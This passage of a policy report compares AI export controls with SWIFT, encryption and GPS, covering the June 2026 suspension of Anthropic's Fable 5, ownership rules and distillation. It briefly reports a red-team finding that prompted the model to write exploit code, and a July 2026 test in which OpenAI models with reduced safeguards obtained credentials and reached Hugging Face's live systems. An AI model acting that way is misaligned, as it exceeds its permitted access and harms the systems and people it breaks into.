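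On international payments, this record favours the view that controls work when applied at the right points. Twelve years after work on SPFS began, it had fewer than 600 members, and its foreign recruitment had slowed sharply after an initial surge. The view that cut-offs speed migration is right that threats lead states to build alternatives, and it fits Russia's domestic payments. It fits bystanders less well, since they joined CIPS in large numbers but mostly kept SWIFT too.

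Russia's experience also gives some support to the view that SWIFT is a poor guide to AI. Russia had a working messaging system within about three years, and it could handle SWIFT's own message formats. The system was held back by a lack of foreign banks that had a reason to join and didn't fear being punished for it, not by engineering.

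## How an AI model differs from a payment network

SPFS, Russia's alternative to SWIFT, was working within about three years but attracted few foreign banks. A replacement for a frontier model is useful even if no one else adopts it, which is the main reason to doubt that the experience with payment networks applies to AI. However, models become outdated quickly and need scarce chips, and these differences make them harder to replace.

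| Feature | Payment network | AI model | Is migration easier than in payments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value from other users | Nearly all its value | Very little, apart from tools, skills and integrations | Much easier |
| Cost of copying | Anyone can copy the message formats, but not the membership | Almost nothing for published weights; users of a hosted model never receive them | Easier with open weights |
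| Revocability | The provider can end access | The provider can end hosted access, but nobody can recall published weights | Easier with open weights, otherwise similar |
| Speed of obsolescence | Slow | Newer models overtake it within months | Easier to start, harder to sustain |
| Number of suppliers | One dominant network | Several companies, nearly all the leading ones in two countries | Easier, unless a government restricts all its companies |
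| Physical inputs | Ordinary computers | Large numbers of advanced chips | Harder |

### What other users add

Suppose 100 banks trade equally with one another. A bank's gain from a payment system is the share of its trade that it does with other members. If ten banks belong, each can use it to pay nine of its 99 partners, which covers 9 per cent of its trade. If 50 belong, each can pay 49 partners, which covers about half its trade.

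Suppose joining costs a bank as much as it would gain from reaching the partners that make up 20 per cent of its trade. No bank has a reason to join until about 20 others have, so the system can stay tiny even if all 100 banks would be better off inside it. Real trade is less evenly spread, so a bank that sends half its payments to Russia could gain a lot from a system that covers only Russia, unless it can already reach its Russian partners through SWIFT.

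SWIFT's history shows this effect. In *The Long-Term Effect of Digital Innovation on Bank Performance*, Scott, Van Reenen and Zachariadis (2017) studied 6,848 banks in 29 countries, going back to the network's first operations in 1977. They found that joining had a large effect on long-run profits, especially for small banks, and that there were significant network effects.

A translator in Hanoi, by contrast, gets the same translation from a model whether the model has a thousand users or a billion. Other users matter mainly through their effect on the service around the model. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, argues that customers buy a service and that the weights are only one input to it. A company that changes models may have to reconnect its databases, reset permissions, and rewrite prompts and tests tuned to the old one. Its staff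 also lose their chat histories. A popular model attracts more tools and more developers who know how to use it, and its provider can learn from customers' corrections.

Open models have the same advantage. Gomes reports that Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that users increasingly published adapted versions and add-ons. A ministry that picks a popular open model can use some of this work.

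These ties are still weaker than a payment network's, because a company can rebuild its own integrations without persuading anyone else to move. A bank that leaves SWIFT for another system needs its partners to join that system too.

### How firmly users are attached

Much of the evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models. A study that Taboga cites found that closed models (those whose weights are private) handled about 80 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic from May to September 2025. They cost $1.86 per million tokens (fragments of text) on average, compared with $0.23 for open models that performed about 90 per cent as well on tests. Customers were evidently paying for something besides test performance.

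Taboga estimates that closed models from the four leading US developers fell from 62 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic in January 2026 to 23 per cent in July. Their traffic nearly tripled over those six months, so their share fell mostly because traffic to other models grew even faster. Some customers did leave outright, including the start-up Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

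OpenRouter data probably make switching look easier than it is for most users. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, notes that the data omit people who use ChatGPT's own app and overrepresent programming and role-play. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that closed models kept the high-value work while open models dominated cheap, high-volume jobs. Open models' share of tokens therefore overstates how much high-value work has moved to them.

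Many people use several models at once instead of choosing one. Fradkin found this in all four popular apps examined in early 2025, and also found that use of a new model jumped on release and settled within weeks. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of 237 mostly tech-savvy people, 82 per cent used at least two AI assistants. Banks that joined CIPS and kept SWIFT did much the same, but it took them years.

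### Copies, ageing and chips

A rival that copied SWIFT's message formats would still lack the members that make the network useful, whereas a copy of a published model works on its own. A rival can also imitate a hosted model through distillation (training on its outputs), but Taboga explains why the imitation may fail at long tasks. It has learned how the stronger model acts in the situations that model encounters, but its own mistakes lead it into unfamiliar ones. If it has a 1 per cent chance of making such a mistake at each step, the chance of at least one in 50 steps is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 per cent. Taboga considers it an open question how much this protects the leading developers.

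A model also goes out of date in a way that a payment system doesn't. SPFS can carry the same kind of payment order in 2026 as it did in 2017, and banks don't need it to become more capable. A model's weights contain nothing about events after its training ended, and competing models keep improving. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 overtook Kimi K3 within days of K3's release. A country that switches from frontier models to an open model therefore has to keep finding newer ones or fall further behind.

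Falling behind may matter less for routine work, since the owner of a model that already sorts invoices well enough has little reason to replace it. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) measured requests to hosted open-weight models and found that older versions stayed in heavy use. Among the models compared, DeepSeek-V3/R1 received about 32 per cent of requests and the later DeepSeek-V3.2 about 25 per cent.

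Having several AI suppliers gives a customer better protection in a dispute with one company than in a dispute with Washington, because American suppliers all answer to the same government. The Asset's *Access not ownership key to AI sovereignty outside US*, an opinion piece, argues that restricting one model loses much of its strategic value if users can switch easily to another. But two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to about 20 vetted organisations at the government's request, and did not release it widely until 9 July. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, all 50 of the top-ranked foundation models come from the United States or China, so a customer who switches between them still depends on one of those two governments.

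The clearest reason AI is harder to replace than a payment network is its dependence on physical inputs. The largest open models need specialised hardware even to answer questions. Days after releasing Kimi K3, a near-frontier model, Moonshot had to stop taking new subscriptions because it did not have enough chips to meet demand.

### When is it worth leaving?

A simple rule brings some of these features together. Let F be the value of a frontier model to a user over a year, O the value of the best substitute, L the loss from a sudden interruption, and p the chance of a cut-off that year. Staying is better if:

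(1 − p)F − pL > O

In other words, p is below (F − O)/(F + L). To illustrate with invented numbers, if F = 100, O = 80 and L = 60, the user should leave once p passes 20/160, or 12.5 per cent. Staying is worth 84 at a 10 per cent risk, which is more than the substitute's 80, but only 68 at a 20 per cent risk.

| Invented case | Leave once the risk passes |
|---|---|
| F = 100, O = 80, L = 60 | 12.5% |
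| The substitute improves to O = 90 | 6.3% |
| An interruption costs twice as much, L = 120 | 9.1% |
| The substitute is a payment network with few members, O = 10 | 56% |

Halving the gap between the frontier model and the substitute halves the risk of losing access that a user will tolerate. A developer can therefore prompt as many users to switch by publishing a better open model as a government can by making its threats more alarming. The last row is closer to a bank's position. A bank's alternative to SWIFT is poor because few others have joined it, so the bank stays with SWIFT even if it thinks exclusion is quite likely.

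The rule leaves out an important option, which is to keep using the frontier model with a substitute ready. Suppose the backup costs 3 a year to maintain and reduces the loss in a sudden switch from 60 to 10. The user's expected value is then (1 − p) × 100 + p × (80 − 10) − 3. This beats staying without a backup once p passes about 2 per cent, and leaving is better only above about 57 per cent. On these numbers, most worried users should add a supplier and stay, so wider use of substitutes doesn't by itself mean that users have given up the original model.

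The rule describes third countries because they still have access to lose. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, made a similar argument about a US regulation of January 2025 that would have capped most countries' imports of advanced chips. It predicted that countries which had accepted controls on China would reconsider once they saw that Washington could treat them the same way. They might build a less advanced AI industry together, or turn to open models as an "escape hatch", since the regulation's controls on model weights exempted published weights. Washington rescinded the regulation in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect, so the prediction was never properly tested.

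L and O will differ between users even within one country. Okhodjaev's essay on institutions that depend on foreign AI contrasts users such as a university, a ministry that processes documents and a bank that scores loans. A university might get through the 19 days when the June order interrupted access to Fable 5, while a bank might have to stop lending. The bank's substitute may also be worth less. Okhodjaev warns that a Central Asian bank exposed to secondary sanctions would have to treat adopting a Chinese model as a compliance risk in itself.

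A state that has already lost access cannot be deterred by the threat of a cut-off, so it compares O, the value of its best substitute, with the value of evasion. Suppose intermediaries cost 10 and the provider has a 20 per cent chance of catching the user and causing the same loss of 60. Evasion is then worth 0.8 × 100 − 10 − 0.2 × 60, or 58. The state should use a substitute worth 80, but evade if the best substitute is worth only 50. If this is roughly right, better open models should reduce evasion by excluded states but also give third countries more reason to leave.

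### Encryption: forty years of control, then collapse

People often cite American encryption controls as a failure, but they lasted a long time. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, judge that export controls held back the spread of encryption for forty of their fifty years. (Both worked for the computer maker Sun Microsystems, which had a commercial interest in looser rules.)

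The export controls on encryption worked partly by weakening products sold at home. An exporter needed a separate licence for each sale and had to name the final customer, which was impractical for software sold through resellers. American computer companies typically made more than half their sales abroad and didn't want to maintain two versions, so they often left strong encryption out of both. In 1992 the government agreed to quickly approve some products with keys of up to 40 bits. An ordinary computer could break such a key in about a month. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 56-bit key takes about 65,000 (2¹⁶) times as long.

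The internet then created a demand for secure commerce that these products couldn't meet. Open-source software also made the rules easy to get around, because foreign programmers could add strong encryption to American programs. While a grand jury was investigating Philip Zimmermann, the author of the email encryption program PGP, MIT Press published the program's code as a book in type that computers could easily scan. The government didn't challenge the book, and the investigation ended without charges.

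*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) lists 805 foreign products from 35 countries, 149 more than in December 1997. Hoffman and colleagues judged their average quality comparable to that of American products. Some foreign sellers advertised that buying American meant red tape and weak encryption. Brokat, a German company, won half of Europe's internet banking market after offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers.

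The evidence that the controls caused exit is weaker than it seems. An industry group opposed to the controls helped fund the survey, which counted products rather than sales. The spread of the internet would have produced many foreign products anyway. A US government study in 1996 had found that American software still dominated world markets.

In January 2000, Washington gave up most of its controls on encryption exports. It stopped trying to keep a widely available product from the whole world and concentrated on a few customers. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* notes that the new rules still excluded seven states that Washington accused of supporting terrorism. The government also kept the power to review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and military organisations, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy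 Report*.

Published weights, unlike hosted models, are as easy to copy as encryption software. But a good cipher can stay secure for decades on an ordinary computer, while a copied model falls behind newer ones and may need expensive chips. Encryption is also more like a payment network than a model is, since the sender and the receiver both need it. Diffie and Landau observe that encryption loses most of its benefit unless coverage is nearly universal, which may help explain why encryption controls lasted so long. A person can use a model even if nobody else has it, so controls on published weights should fail faster than encryption controls did.

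### Satellite navigation: a second system beside the first

Europe's decision to build Galileo is better evidence that allies react to the mere possibility of denial. The European Commission's *Galileo* (1999) started the programme, and its official summary on EUR-Lex calls dependence on GPS a strategic problem because Europe did not control the system. Washington pressed Europe not to build Galileo. French president Jacques Chirac replied in 2001 that without it the EU would become an "industrial and economic vassal of the United States", as Aviation Today (2002) reported. The European Space Agency's *Why Europe needs Galileo* gives independence as the main reason for building it.

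Besides fearing denial, Europe expected large economic returns from Galileo and wanted service guarantees that the American military didn't offer. Woodward and Rogoyski also cite possible denial as a motive for China's BeiDou, but only in one sentence, so Galileo is the better-documented case.

Europe first developed a less ambitious system, EGNOS, from the mid-1990s. It made GPS more accurate but, as Inside GNSS's *Inside Galileo* explains, still depended on American satellites. Galileo did not offer its first services until December 2016, almost 18 years after the Commission's proposal. Even then, Europe wasn't trying to leave GPS. An EU explanation published by EUbusiness says that people "can and will continue to use existing systems", and that having more satellites will improve the service. Galileo is therefore an example of the backup in the choice rule, and a poor example of migration.

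Satellite navigation differs from AI in several ways. A GPS receiver only receives signals, so the United States can't close one person's account as Anthropic can. The satellites can serve another billion users at no extra cost, whereas every question to a model uses computing power. Europe also built Galileo to match a technology that was fairly stable, whereas the owner of a cluster for training frontier models has to keep reinvesting to stay at the frontier. The EU's transport commissioner, Neil Kinnock, put the original cost of Galileo at under €3 billion over ten years, according to FlightGlobal. A frontier training cluster costs at least that much in dollars. Allies may want their own frontier model for the same reason that they wanted Galileo, but they would find it much harder to keep one competitive.

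### Which part of AI is most like SWIFT?

Hosted access to an AI model most closely resembles access to SWIFT, because the user depends on a continuing service and a government with authority over the provider can choose whom to exclude. Integrations also give users a reason to stay with a provider, but a much weaker one than SWIFT's network of thousands of banks. Past exclusions from SWIFT are therefore a better guide to how a cut-off from hosted AI would work than to how long excluded users would go without a substitute.

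Renting chips is more like holding a correspondent account in New York. A ministry that has a model's weights but no chips can't run the model, just as a bank that can send payment messages but has no account can't pay anyone in dollars. In payments, the threat to close accounts was harder to escape than the loss of messaging, which is a reason to take controls on computing power seriously.

Published weights are the form of AI access least like SWIFT. Users have no membership that the supplier can revoke, and they can keep running a model they have downloaded even if the supplier later wants to cut them off. The supplier can still withhold the next version, but that is more like a software company ending updates than a bank losing its connection to SWIFT.

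## Blocking hosted models by country, owner and nationality

A provider can end hosted access within hours, but only for users it can identify. American AI companies have excluded customers by the country they are in and by who owns them. The US order of June 2026 excluded people by nationality, which proved much harder to check.

### Where the customer is

OpenAI's *Supported Countries and Territories* lists where the company offers its API. Anyone who uses the service elsewhere, or offers it to others there, risks losing their account. Okhodjaev reports that the list leaves out Russia and Belarus but includes most of Central Asia. The list also includes Afghanistan, whose Taliban rulers are under American sanctions, which suggests that OpenAI didn't simply copy the US government's list of adversaries.

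In mid-2024 OpenAI began to enforce its country restrictions more strictly against traffic from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. As Okhodjaev points out, none of them had been on its list of supported countries, so this was not a withdrawal. The stricter enforcement implies that plenty of people there had been using the service anyway.

OpenAI also blocks users whose payment method comes from an unsupported country, according to its *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*. Russian customers can therefore be blocked for their payment method as well as their location, and payment sanctions make paying even harder. The location checks are fairly crude, since someone who connects during a trip to an unsupported country may keep getting error messages after returning home.

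### Who owns the customer

Anthropic also excludes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. In September 2025 it said that companies from such places were still using its models, for instance through subsidiaries incorporated in other countries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) raises the concern that governments like China's can compel these companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever they operate. The new rule bars any organisation more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from an unsupported region, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025).

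Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reported that an Anthropic executive expected the rule to cost "the low hundreds of millions of dollars" in revenue. That figure also roughly measures how much business had been getting past the country rule.

The US Treasury uses a similar test for sanctions and treats a company as blocked if blocked persons own at least half of it. A test like this can miss an investor who holds only 40 per cent of the shares but controls the company because the other shareholdings are small. The test also works better for large corporate customers, which have registered owners and sign contracts, than for someone who opens an account with an email address and a bank card.

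### What the June order covered

Neither company's rule would exclude a German firm in Berlin or a Chinese engineer who works for an American firm in California. The June order covered both. In a letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to get a licence before exporting Fable 5 or Mythos 5 "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in News Times, 2026). A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is not a US citizen or permanent resident, or any company incorporated outside the United States.

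The three approaches produce different results for the same users:

| User | Country list | Ownership rule | June order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese company's office in Shanghai | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Its wholly owned subsidiary in Singapore | Allowed | Excluded | Excluded |
| Chinese engineer on a work visa at an American firm in California | Allowed | Allowed | Excluded |
| German firm in Berlin | Allowed | Allowed | Excluded |
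| American employee of a Chinese company's US-incorporated subsidiary in Texas | Allowed | Excluded | Allowed |

The June order was much broader than the ownership rule, but only the ownership rule would catch the case in the last row. The order depended on location as well as nationality. It covered exports to any destination, so an American using the model in Paris arguably needed a licence too. Only Americans at home were clearly outside the order, and they lost access anyway.

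### Why everyone lost access

Anthropic had released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyber-attacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it, for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

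The two sides disagree about how serious the flaw was. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the flaw gave users a working cyber-weapon. In Sacks's account, the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed the control only after the company refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a narrow technique that exposed a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

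Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from that result, but it named the models, so others could check the finding. More than 80 cybersecurity executives also said in a signed letter that the threat was overstated. Neither point settles whether Anthropic had dismissed a reasonable request to fix the problem.

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain the security concern. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by lawyers who represented a customer suing over the order. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

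More time might not have solved the problem. Many people use a model through another company's product and have no account with the model's developer. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns affected businesses that they might have to control every internal tool, automated agent and customer service that could pass a foreign national's request to a restricted model. An American software company with ten thousand users would have to know each user's citizenship, or at least keep foreign nationals away from any feature that relied on Fable 5.

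### How the models came back

On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, while Fable 5 remained unavailable. The exemption covered the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards. It had a small number of known customers, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5. Approval under the exemption also depended on the employer, so nobody had to check each user's passport.

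Four days later Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company had trained a new classifier, an automated filter that checks requests and answers, which blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. An order aimed at foreigners therefore ended with a restriction on certain uses of the model that applied equally to Americans.

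Anthropic had also promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for releases and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to restore the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane's lawyers object that the letter includes no criteria for restoring it and no right to a hearing or an appeal. Anthropic's customers, who had no part in the negotiations, could therefore lose the model again without warning.

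### GPT-5.6 and the approved list

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through something similar that month without an export-control order. President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, which set up a voluntary scheme for the most capable models. A developer may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners. The order states that this part does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. Officials had until 1 August to design the scheme, including a classified testing process to decide which models it covers.

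In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 while agencies tested it, according to Okhodjaev. Lutnick also phoned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to warn him against going ahead without agreement from agencies beyond the Commerce Department. OpenAI gave the government the names of the 20 or so organisations that could use the model from 26 June. According to an internal memo, the government was approving access one customer at a time. After the general release on 9 July, a White House spokesperson said that the government had given no approval and that companies didn't need it.

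OpenAI could legally have refused, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. It called the arrangement a "short-term step" in a statement quoted by Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

An approved list is the strictest of these controls because it excludes everyone by default. It is also the easiest to enforce, since a provider can get to know 20 customers. But it can't last long for a commercial model, because it shuts out nearly everyone who would pay to use the model. Axios reports that OpenAI called the government's reviews unsustainable.

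### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department's authority over exports comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations under it. The department regularly sends companies private letters telling them they need a licence for a particular sale, most often of chips or chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* therefore finds nothing new in the type of letter Anthropic received, but it calls the letter's breadth unprecedented, since the letter covered every foreigner in the world.

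For the letter to be lawful, the department needed to establish roughly three things:

1. The models are something that the export rules cover.
2. Letting a foreigner use one counts as exporting it.
3. There is a legal ground for requiring a licence.

It is uncertain whether the rules cover the models. The rules cover "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Mayer Brown notes that the letter never identified that item. Even the January 2025 rule, since rescinded, covered only model weights, not models as such.

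Someone who uses Fable 5 never receives its weights or source code. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department did not treat remote use of software as an export, as long as the provider handed over no technology or source code. Companies have since relied on those opinions, which were still on the department's website in June.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also cites a 2016 rule under which technology counts as released only if it is actually revealed, not merely accessible. On this reading, the department had no power to stop a foreigner in California from using the model.

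The department never published a defence of the order, but the essay suggests that access may give away the technology, because a user who asks a model enough questions can train another model on the answers, a process called distillation. The essay counters this defence by comparing models to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the rules on releases to foreigners within the United States still exclude that version. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make access to a model an export.

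This is a good argument about the existing rules but a weaker one about what the rules should be, because distillation may give a competitor much more than reverse engineering usually does.

Rozenshtein suggests that the department could also base its case on the model's answers. If an answer contains information that someone needs to build a controlled item, such as software for a cyber-attack, the answer might be technology, and the provider clearly releases it to the user. But this argument would cover only dangerous answers. To ban all foreign use on this basis, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters didn't work well enough to stop them, which the two sides disagreed about. The Harvard essay also objects that the letter restricted the models and didn't mention their answers.

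On the third point, the letter cited two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and the other concerns the risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in particular countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the second has some factual basis, given what these models can reportedly do in cyber-attacks. It is much harder to see how a risk from Russian military intelligence justifies a licence requirement for civilians in countries such as Denmark.

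Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick about these provisions on 18 June. They asked whether the department had followed the consultation process that the first provision requires, and whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

Sanctions law might have fit better in one respect, since the Treasury's Russia sanctions already cover some cloud services. But the statute behind those sanctions exempts "informational materials", and a model's answers may well qualify. The House bill on remote access would address the problem more directly. The bill also suggests that the department lacks this power now, because Congress would hardly need to grant it otherwise.

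No court ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the department's powers. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

The order's opponents probably have the better legal argument. This made little difference in June, because Anthropic complied the same evening and the order ended before a judge could rule. SWIFT had likewise given in to American pressure over Iranian banks in 2018. A company that faces criminal penalties will usually obey first, so a government can use a legally doubtful power effectively for a few weeks. A control meant to last for years would be harder to sustain, because courts would have time to rule.

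### Resold access and distillation

Some excluded users get in through a company that is allowed to use the model. The company may be a subsidiary, as in the cases that led to Anthropic's ownership rule, or it may resell its access. OpenAI's terms forbid both using the service in unsupported places and offering it there. But a provider knows much more about its customers than about the people those customers serve. If a firm in a permitted country sends ten thousand requests a day, the provider may not be able to tell whether they come from the firm's staff or from paying users in Moscow.

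Providers can cut off resold access once they find it, but a distilled model keeps working after the account used to build it is closed. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models to build competing ones, but distillation is a common technique and not illegal in itself.

In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported that month. In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026).

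Reuters also reports a disagreement about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. An unnamed US official said Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The official works for a government that wants to restrict access, and the other two may want to protect the developers' reputation, so neither account is strong evidence by itself. A comparison of similar models trained with and without American outputs would be better evidence.

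The dates cast a little doubt on the claim by the White House's Michael Kratsios that Moonshot built Kimi K3 by distilling Fable 5. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. By then Fable 5 had been publicly available for less than three weeks in total, from 9 to 12 June and again from 1 July. Kratsios could still be right, because developers can use distillation late in training. But it is hard to believe that distillation over so short a period accounts for most of what K3 can do, unless Moonshot had earlier access or had also distilled older models.

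If the accusation is broadly true, it suggests that blocks on hosted models don't work well, because American developers already excluded users in China and Anthropic had added its ownership rule a year earlier. A developer needs a great many of a model's answers to train on them, but it can collect them without permission, technical support or a stable account.

### How this compares with banks

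These blocks are better at stopping ordinary organisations than determined ones. A hospital in Tehran or a bank in Moscow can't sign a contract with OpenAI, connect the model to its databases and rely on still having access next month. Against organisations like these, the block probably works about as well as a SWIFT ban does against the banks it names.

Even very good account checks won't keep out a determined user who loses little from each failed attempt and can keep trying. Suppose, for illustration, that a provider's checks catch 95 per cent of the accounts that excluded users open. A business that opens one account has a 5 per cent chance of keeping it, while a group that opens 100 has a more than 99 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of keeping at least one. A provider that can link the accounts to one another will do better, because it can close them together.

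A failed attempt to evade restrictions has more serious consequences in banking than with hosted models. A bank that stops a sanctioned company's payment may freeze the money, and the company can't easily set up another hundred companies with bank accounts. Banks have to establish who their customers are before opening an account, and a payment message includes the names of both the payer and the recipient. A request to a model normally doesn't include the user's name or nationality.

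Banks also have a long record of penalties to learn from, including those in the Iranian cases. Some of the penalised banks had deleted names from payment messages, so identification didn't prevent all evasion, but it did give investigators evidence to find. The penalties made other banks so cautious that many turned away lawful business. Anthropic was cautious in the same way when it switched off its models for Americans. A bank that is unsure about Iranian customers can refuse all Iranians, but Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it had to refuse everyone.

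A leak can also do more damage in AI than in banking. If a bank wrongly lets through a $1 million payment, the sanctioned party gains $1 million, whereas if an AI provider misses a distillation campaign, the party behind it may end up with a model it can copy for millions of people. A year of nearly perfect enforcement could therefore be worth less in AI than in banking if the provider missed a large campaign.

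AI providers have one advantage over banks, because they can see what their users are doing. A bank sees that a company in Dubai has paid for machine parts, but has to guess whether they are for tractors or missiles. An AI provider can read the request itself. Anthropic used this kind of monitoring in 2025 to catch an espionage group that it linked to the Chinese state. The group had got past the ban on users in China and used Anthropic's model against about 30 organisations. Anthropic shut the operation down, but by then the group had broken into a few of those organisations.

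## Controls on model weights, chips and rented computing power

To use a model without a provider, a country needs the model's weights and enough chips to run them. The United States has tried to control both. It restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, wrote a rule on closed weights in January 2025 and restricted the renting of chips in overseas data centres in November 2026. Only the controls on chip sales have been in force long enough to have a track record.

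### The 2025 diffusion rule

In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It would have required a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, roughly ten times as many as GPT-4 took. It also limited who could buy chips, and CSIS describes three tiers of countries:

- Eighteen close allies and chipmaking partners, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy as many as they liked.
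- Most other countries, including India, Israel and Poland, could each import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s (Nvidia's standard AI chip at the time) up to the end of 2027. Companies that passed security checks could get more.
- Countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, could expect a refusal.

The middle tier's allowance of 50,000 H100s was large enough to perform 10²⁶ training operations in about two months, if a country put all the chips in one cluster. This estimate assumes that an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and that developers get about 40 per cent of that in training, as they typically do. The cap would have restricted countries mainly because it was fixed while frontier training runs kept growing. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of a leading model grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year.

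Most of the requirements were due to start on 15 May 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told its officials not to enforce the rule. BIS did not formally repeal it until November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the repeal also removed the export category for model weights.

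Other export controls remained in force. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to any company headquartered in an arms-embargoed country, even if the chips are going to one of its offices elsewhere. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement still applied, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains.

The main remaining tool for controlling models is the private letter, which the department used against Anthropic in June 2026. The export-control specialist Chris McGuire said on ChinaTalk that the Trump administration wasn't enforcing the existing controls on models but had now introduced its own. A letter about weights would probably be easier to defend in court than one about hosted access, because someone who downloads a weight file has clearly received something.

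### Published copies and stolen copies

Nobody can take back the weights of Kimi K3, which Moonshot published on 27 July 2026, because the copies are on other people's machines. A weight file can run without a connection to its developer, and it doesn't expire. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, points out that anyone can also modify published weights, so a developer can't rely on its safeguards surviving.

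Control over closed weights depends on the security of the computers that hold them. A licence requirement restricts companies that want to export weights lawfully, but it doesn't stop theft. Sharing weights with a limited group is also risky. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online.

The diffusion rule would have required approved companies to limit how fast data could leave their systems. A thief with a connection of one gigabit per second could copy a 1.4-terabyte file of model weights in about three hours. At a limit of one megabit per second, copying would take about 130 days, giving the company much longer to notice. But the limit wouldn't stop an employee with physical access to the machines from copying the file onto a portable drive.

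AI companies' defences sometimes fail. Woodward and Rogoyski write that in July 2026, during a test with reduced safeguards, several OpenAI models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The incident suggests that a thief with a capable model could get far into an AI company's network, although the models did not steal frontier weights in this case.

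Stolen weights lose value quickly because open-weight models catch up. Hedlin cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that in July 2026 the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. Someone who stole a closed model for hacking would therefore be only months ahead of anyone using an open one. That lead could still matter a great deal if the thief used it before defenders patched their systems.

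### What a downloaded model needs

Khawam argues that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, if they are applied at the right chokepoints. This argument depends on users needing more than the weight file to run the model, above all hardware.

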